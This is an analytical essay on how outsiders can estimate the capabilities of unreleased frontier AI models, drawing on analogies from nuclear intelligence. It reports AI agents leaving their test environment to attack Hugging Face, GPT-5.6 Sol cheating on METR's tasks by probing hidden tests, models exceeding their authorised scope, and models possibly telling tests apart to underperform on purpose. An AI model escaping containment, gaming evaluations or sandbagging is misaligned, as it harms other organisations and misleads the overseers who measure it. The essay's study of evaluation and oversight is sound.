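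The most recent staff testimony is in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, and many want the companies to be more cautious, which may bias their accounts. But there are many of them, and Pachocki's chart also supports the claim for OpenAI. The sources did not quantify the gap, so readers cannot tell from the article whether "far more" means three months of progress or a year.

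### Published results from unpublished models

Outsiders can check published work without trusting the company. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a large set of results and attributed them only to an "internal frontier model". Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reported that the set contained 722 papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that in September the same model had produced a disputed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

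About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Mathematicians soon found a significant error in three of the other papers, and OpenAI withdrew them.

A proof that has been checked and found correct shows the minimum that the model and its operators can do together, but not how often the model succeeds. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, an outsider can't distinguish a model that usually succeeds from one that got lucky on a few hundred problems out of many thousands. Outsiders also can't tell how much people contributed. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

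Anthropic has provided similar evidence. One of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof.

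This kind of evidence is strongest in mathematics, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on who produced it. A company could not demonstrate skill at AI research or at running a business as clearly. A company can also delay publication. Free Press Journal reports that, according to Pachocki, the mathematical results first appeared one after another in a single internal Slack thread. Outsiders had to wait for OpenAI to publish results that its staff could see as they arrived.

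Some outsiders now see more than others. Later in October OpenAI announced results in computer science and physics, and it left the release of the physics material to a group of outside experts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The blog post *Getting Access* complains that the group is keeping the proofs to itself. It also repeats hearsay that a small circle of American physicists is arranging preferred access to models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If so, a few academics may know a good deal about unreleased models but not be free to discuss them.

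### What the 2026 incidents revealed

Accidents may be the best evidence of hidden models because, like the Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, they are unplanned. In several accidents in 2026, test versions of AI developers' systems got into other organisations' computers.

The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download:

| Date (July 2026) | Event | Who knew what |
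|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face can see traces on its own systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public knows that AI agents were responsible, but not whose |
| 18–19 | OpenAI staff find signs of it in internal logs | Some people at OpenAI suspect their own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | The two companies begin to talk |
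| 21 | OpenAI makes this public | The public knows the developer |

Most of these dates come from 新智元. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, confirms the tracing on 20 July. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Hugging Face could tell that it was under attack, probably by AI agents, but it could not identify their developer. Even if it had, the traces would not have shown that one of the models was unreleased. An analyst who read the disclosure on 16 July could reasonably have suspected criminals using a public model, or a government. Only OpenAI had the logs that established where the attack came from.

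According to 新智元, the agents first tried to leave their test environment around 9 July, so OpenAI also took more than a week to find out what its own models were doing. This somewhat weakens the assumption that insiders always know what outsiders miss.

Public attribution came eight days after the attack ended, which is still quick compared with the decade or more it took at Sverdlovsk. But Hugging Face had a reason to speak up and did so within three days, and OpenAI then confirmed its role. Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 did not become public until September. For about three months, anyone counting such incidents from public sources would have undercounted them without being able to tell.

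Incidents are also a biased sample, because they reveal models that got out of their test environments. A more obedient or better-contained model wouldn't be revealed this way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If this restriction works, the models will be safer, but outsiders will lose one of their few sources of evidence that the company didn't choose to provide.

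### How much capability a lag hides

A lag matters because progress continues during it. Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, at about 15 points a year. If the company's internal models are improving at the same rate:

hidden points = points per year × lag in months ÷ 12

| Lag | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 2.5 |
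| 2.5 months | 3 | 6 |
| 4 months | 5 | 10 |
| 7 months | 9 | 17.5 |
| 10 months | 12 | 25 |

A year of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a four-month lag hides about a third of that difference and a ten-month lag hides most of it. Because it is uncertain when Astra first existed, its gap could be anywhere from one to five points.

The right-hand column shows why comparing lags across years can mislead. The frontier advanced about half as fast before April 2024 as it did afterwards. At the earlier pace, GPT-4's seven-month lag produced a hidden gap of about 4.5 points. A gap that size would now build up in less than four months, so lags could halve without the hidden gap shrinking.

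Changes in the release lag also distort the trend outsiders rely on. Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily by 15 points a year, and its release lag grows from four months to ten over a year. Its public models then advance by only six months' worth of progress, or 7.5 points. Outsiders would conclude that the rate of progress had halved, even though it hadn't changed inside the company. A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is, so some of the acceleration that outsiders measured after 2024 could reflect faster releases.

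These figures are averages. A new method can put an internal model well above the trend, as o1's reasoning probably did. A specialised model can also be far ahead in one subject and ordinary in others. A model that leads by five ECI points could therefore be very far ahead in mathematics.

### Is the hidden gap growing?

Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, for two reasons. First, a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer for doing research than as a product. Second, selling access to a model shows rivals what is possible and lets them use it in their own work, so a company that thinks it is close to winning a lead it could keep may stop selling. AI Frontiers makes much the same argument and points to a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offered only to its own engineers.

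*AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges that its historical evidence is thin. Apart from GPT-4, its main examples are Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024, and a tool that Meta built to test its own software. OpenAI held Voice Engine back at least partly out of caution, and Meta's tool was too specialised to count as a frontier model. None of these examples shows a company withholding its best general model to get ahead.

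Buck and Anders think that incentives currently discourage companies from holding back their models. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 unreleased for seven months because it had a comfortable lead. They argue that with several rivals close behind, it probably couldn't hold back a leading model for that long again. Buck estimates the insiders' advantage by asking how many months early he would have to learn everything he will later know for that to be as useful as a job at a frontier company. He guesses two and a half months, and the median answer from employees he asked was similar.

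They add that employees know mostly about their own company and that insiders are also surprised, for example by DeepSeek's V3 and even by the success of ChatGPT, which some of them had worked on.

The figure of two and a half months is a guess about an outsider like Buck, who often talks to researchers at these companies and hears many rumours. A government analyst who reads only public material would presumably be further behind. The figure also covers everything relevant to making AI safe, including safety techniques and how companies behave, so it isn't an estimate of the gap in capability.

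The two sides mainly disagree about whether one company will soon pull ahead because its models are speeding up its own research, an effect that companies have begun to measure and report. Buck and Anders accept that such a lead could reverse the trend, because a company sure of its lead would be under less pressure to release anything. They also expect rumours to stop at that point, when outsiders would need them most.

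In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released some new models and held back others. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and Bloomberg describes the two companies as being in a heated battle. But OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The mathematics model was still unreleased two months after its first published result. According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, although neither company had announced such a policy. Exame notes that the GPT-6.2 releases were separate from the unreleased systems that worried Mills's sources.

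This looks more like the future that Stix and colleagues predicted, but for a different reason. They expected companies to withhold models mainly for commercial advantage, whereas these companies say they can't yet control their models well enough. A delay in release caused by safety problems should shrink if researchers solve them, but solving them would give a company no reason to release a model it is withholding to stay ahead.

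Buck and Anders were closer to right about information than about releases. In 2026 outsiders often learned within weeks that an important model existed, from a company statement, a published proof or an accident. They then waited months to test it, or never got the chance. An analyst in late November could be fairly confident that OpenAI had a model better than GPT-6.2, but had no independent test results showing how much better.

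## Reading capability from test results

A country can't easily test a long-range missile in secret, because infrared satellites detect the launch and radar tracks the flight. In November 2017 North Korea fired a Hwasong-15 almost straight up. It reached a height of about 4,500 kilometres and came down some 950 kilometres away. From those two numbers outsiders calculated that it could fly about 13,000 kilometres on a normal trajectory, far enough to reach anywhere in the continental United States. They didn't know the weight of its payload, and a heavier one would shorten the range. Seismometers around the world detect nuclear explosions, so outsiders could estimate the yield of North Korea's September 2017 test without its cooperation, though published estimates ranged from about 50 to 250 kilotons.

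An AI evaluation gives off no such signal. It is a program that sends tasks to a model and records the results. Unless something goes wrong, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nothing leaves the company's computers. The test also takes little computing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of each run of one of the foundation's reasoning benchmarks at about $17,000 to $50,000. That buys far too little computing to noticeably change the heat coming off a large data centre.

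### From tasks to a system card

An evaluation starts with tasks whose results somebody can check. METR, for example, uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Testers keep many tasks and answers private because if a model had seen them in training, its score would overstate its ability.

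A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers put it inside a harness, also called scaffolding, which is a program that gives the model tools such as a command line, runs the commands it writes, and controls how much of its earlier work stays in its input. Testers also choose how long the model may reason and whether to switch off its safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous task will look incapable of it.

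They then decide how many attempts to allow. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then over k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the model.

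Finally, the testers score the attempts, using automatic checks, human graders or another model. To turn METR's scores into a time horizon, analysts fit a curve of roughly this form:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is 50 percent.

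Developers publish some of their results in a system card, the report that usually accompanies a new model. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, the card reports that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. This is impressive, but three tasks are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such work, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

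The same analysis estimated the model's time horizon at 87 hours. METR had found only that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Readers who had the card, an outside estimate and an independent test still could not tell whether Mythos Preview could reliably handle two days of work or two weeks.

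*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that model cards cover individual models at release, but not how a company organises its research or how much of that research AI agents now do. Some other omissions are unavoidable, because hidden test questions would no longer test the next model reliably if the company published them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

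In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had good access, including to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with these runs:

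| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. The curve shows why. Solving it for h gives:

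h = t × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/b)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.6 and the model completes 55 percent of eight-hour tasks without cheating. Its time horizon is then about 11 hours. If it cheated on another 35 percent and the testers counted those runs as successes, its success rate would be 90 percent and its horizon more than 300 hours. METR's real calculation is more complicated because it fits all the tasks together, but the effect is the same. When a model passes nearly everything, the task length at which it would fail half the time is far beyond the longest task tested, so it has to be extrapolated from the curve.

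Discarding the cheating runs does not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR's interval for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so its upper end was less than five times its lower end.

None of the three rules is obviously right. When a model cheats, testers learn that it found a shortcut, but little about whether it could have done the task without one. Finding the shortcut may itself take considerable skill of a kind that is important in hacking. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester who worded them differently might have got different numbers.

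METR considered none of the figures robust, but still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Although METR was an independent tester with access to the model, it based this judgment on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which any outsider can extend.

### GPT-6 Astra and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

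OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a few weeks before Astra's launch, explains most of the difference. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 percent, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Staff examined the games and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

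OpenAI's staff changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long histories.

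| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned before each move, as long as its reasoning was preserved. Without preserved reasoning, its score varied from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

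The Standard harness is better for comparing companies or following progress, because it tests every model under the same conditions. On that harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was 55 points. The press widely reported a gain of 92 points, from 7.8 to 99.9, but those two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. The higher score is probably more useful for warning, since a company using the model internally has good reason to let it remember what it is doing.

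ARC Prize does not claim that Astra, which scored 99.9 percent, has general human-level intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. The benchmark also can't measure how much better the next model is, because Astra's score is already close to the maximum.

### Measures of AI doing AI research

The ability to improve AI may be the most important capability to detect early, because it could make progress faster than every later forecast predicts. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how far this ability has advanced and that the evidence has to come from inside the AI companies.

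In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

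According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Outsiders can use the same scale, but without those records they can't rate the work again to check the 26 percent figure.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But a share of work is not a speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, relates the two. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

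overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads became ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would be only 1.3 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but the index doesn't show how much larger.

OpenAI uses different measures. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Outsiders can't rerun these measurements because they depend on OpenAI's own projects and staff. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent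 effort for each human workday, but they warn that it is uncertain how quantities like this relate to progress. No one can tell from 5.7 workdays and 26 percent which company is further ahead.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also estimated the speedup directly in its August 2026 risk report, concluding that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report, from February, and found its conclusion on AI research inadequately supported, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and vaguely framed, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

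In November METR published its own study, based on about 11 weeks with internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also judged that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

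The two estimates are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the past. METR's best estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index was a 1.9-fold rise in pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold, still less than double. But AI was already helping before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number.

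Staff gave much higher figures. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly in informal polls and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. The higher and lower figures are still compatible. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, went no faster, the company would speed up by about 1.8 times.

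Scores from unreleased models added little to what outsiders could learn about the rate of progress from public data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past public scores and checked which best predicted scores it had held back. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models, but the difference is small beside METR's 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

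Access to Anthropic's internal models and compute figures helped explain the pace of progress. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The newer internal models made that argument hard to maintain. METR also saw Anthropic's compute figures, so it could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress.

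### Results withheld and results that nobody has

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and might reveal, from mysteries, to which nobody has the answer. AI test results include both.

Anthropic kept the scores of its unreleased models secret. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's report. Anthropic's staff also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, on the reasons. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be good, but Anthropic has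 the scores and the evidence, and outsiders would have them too if it decided to release them.

Even if OpenAI released every log from METR's tests of Sol, readers would still have to choose between a time horizon of 11 hours and one of more than 270. To settle this, someone would have to build longer tasks that the model can't cheat on and measure how long skilled people take to do them. The same work would be needed to measure Mythos Preview's horizon more precisely than "above 16 hours". McCandlish himself wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data came in.

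Capability is harder to read from test results when models recognise that they are being tested. METR's *Notes* summarises a study from November 2026 in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. Such a model could in principle behave well on alignment tests or deliberately perform badly on capability tests. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 in 2025 by having an AI system review the model's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes such underperformance as unlikely. That check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

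Withheld results usually make companies look less advanced than they are, and an analyst can partly correct for this by allowing for the release lag. Measurement problems can distort an outsider's estimate in either direction. ARC Prize's harness made Sol look weak, while accepting the runs in which Sol cheated on METR's tasks would have made it look extraordinarily strong.

Disclosure would not have prevented the mistake over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI was puzzled when Sol scored 7.8 percent, even though it had the model, its private reasoning and the people who had trained it. Its staff found the cause only by going through the games.

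## Getting information from inside the developers

Outsiders have used more than satellites to assess North Korea's plutonium. Much of what the public knows about the Yongbyon reactor comes from the country's own 1992 declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and from the inspections that followed. A fair comparison with AI therefore has to include what developers declare and whom they let in.

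The 1992 case illustrates what inspectors can add. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples and measured their americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then dates the work:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

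Plutonium separated one, two and three years earlier would show ratios of about 5, 10 and 16 percent. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two suspected waste sites that North Korea seemed to have disguised. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors knew that North Korea's declaration was wrong, though they still didn't know how much plutonium the country had.

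Fischer (2026) argues in *Too much information, too little IAEA* that open-source work on nuclear sites is most effective alongside on-site inspections. But inspectors can go only where a state lets them. North Korea built its enrichment hall after expelling them in 2009, and the treaty does not oblige China to open its silo fields.

No treaty gives inspectors access to AI developers. Information from inside these companies reaches outsiders through voluntary reports, evaluators, legal duties and employees.

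### Voluntary reports

System cards leave out much of what happens before a release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate reports on the models a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not it also sells them.

| Category | What a developer would disclose | Main risks of disclosure |
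|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and any jump beyond its public models | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work unsteered, and how much of their work experts review | Reveals proprietary methods and attracts scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems and attempts to defeat them | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, evade the safeguards |
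| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company handles incidents | Embarrasses the company and may discourage it from examining itself closely |

To limit the risks, they suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. At 15 ECI points a year, the frontier advances by nearly four points in 90 days. Outsiders' information could therefore still go out of date, but by less than when they have to wait for a release.

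Anthropic's early results for Mythos Preview were a disclosure of this kind. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model had by then been available inside the company for at least six weeks, while Buck and Anders give a figure of one month. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely.

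Outsiders cannot properly check such reports without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its models' risks, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because published claims leave a record that regulators can use later. That argument is plausible for deliberate deception but applies less to honest mistakes, and the understatement that METR found in Anthropic's August risk report may have been an honest mistake.

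### Outside evaluators

Developers have usually given evaluators very little time to test models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the best compilation of the figures, though an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

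The best-documented exception is GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release and evaluated for three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. miclchen's list could include only models whose testing periods are public, so it may not be representative.

Giving testers more time before release would improve the tests but would not necessarily warn the public earlier, because results tend to be published when the model is released. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests took place before broad internal deployment, and the answers included before, after and partly before.

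One exercise in early 2026 avoided this problem by studying internal models without waiting for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about their pace of progress. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

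Developers can also refuse access altogether. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which caused concern in the British government (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

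Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

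METR's November study of Anthropic showed the value of deep access and how much redactions can remove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. This information would help outside analysts estimate capability from a count of chips.

OpenAI has offered less. In September, it published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

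Developers give outside assessors access on varying terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it plans to disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused.

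Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they may not publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this view. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention the stronger pledge.

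The choice of subjects may limit outsiders who want warning of new capabilities more than the restrictions on access do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will examine. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developer, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, while Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the projects is chiefly meant to measure how capable the unreleased models are or how quickly they are improving.

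Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or "missing key details". IAEA inspectors could date plutonium from a small sample, but evaluators have no comparable measurement for checking whether a developer's account of its models is complete.

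### What the law requires

The most relevant laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The code of practice spells out the EU law in more detail for companies that sign it.

| Duty | Recipient | Timing | Unreleased models | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: summary of risks from internal use | State emergency office, in confidence | Every three months | Covered | Since January 2026 |
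| California: critical safety incidents | State emergency office, in confidence | Within 15 days | Covered | Since January 2026 |
| California: report on a new model | Public | At release | Not covered | Since January 2026 |
| EU code: report on a model and its uses | European Commission | Around market launch | Disputed | Since August 2025 |
| EU code: serious incidents | European Commission | 2 to 15 days | Disputed | Since August 2025 |
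| New York: summary of risks from internal use | State, in confidence | Every three months | Covered | From January 2027 |

California's quarterly summary comes closest to what an outside analyst would want. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the summary covers catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident of certain kinds. A company could have a model that doubled the speed of its research and conclude that it had no such risk to report. Charnock and colleagues also note that the Act does not specify what a company must disclose about internal deployments.

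The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported.

In Europe, it is unclear when the duties begin. The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the market, and its introductory text exempts some purely internal uses. Kwon and Casper (2026) identify ambiguity about scope as a gap that can let internal systems escape regulation. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* mentions a memorandum that presents arguments for including internal deployment, along with possible exceptions and objections.

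The European Commission may get early notice of a new model, because a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model it intends to market will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the company could know this before training finishes. But Llama 3.1 405B passed that threshold in 2024, so the Commission would learn little from a frontier developer's notice except that another large model was coming.

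Enforcement relies heavily on self-reporting. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require an outside evaluation that might expose one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be required to submit the quarterly summary.

Lawsuits may reveal more than routine reports because they can bring internal documents into the public record. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. But court cases usually take far too long to provide a warning.

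### Employees

Some of the best evidence about unreleased models has come from insiders, including those who leaked information about Q* and those who spoke to Mills. They gave names, dates and broad comparisons, but hardly any measurements.

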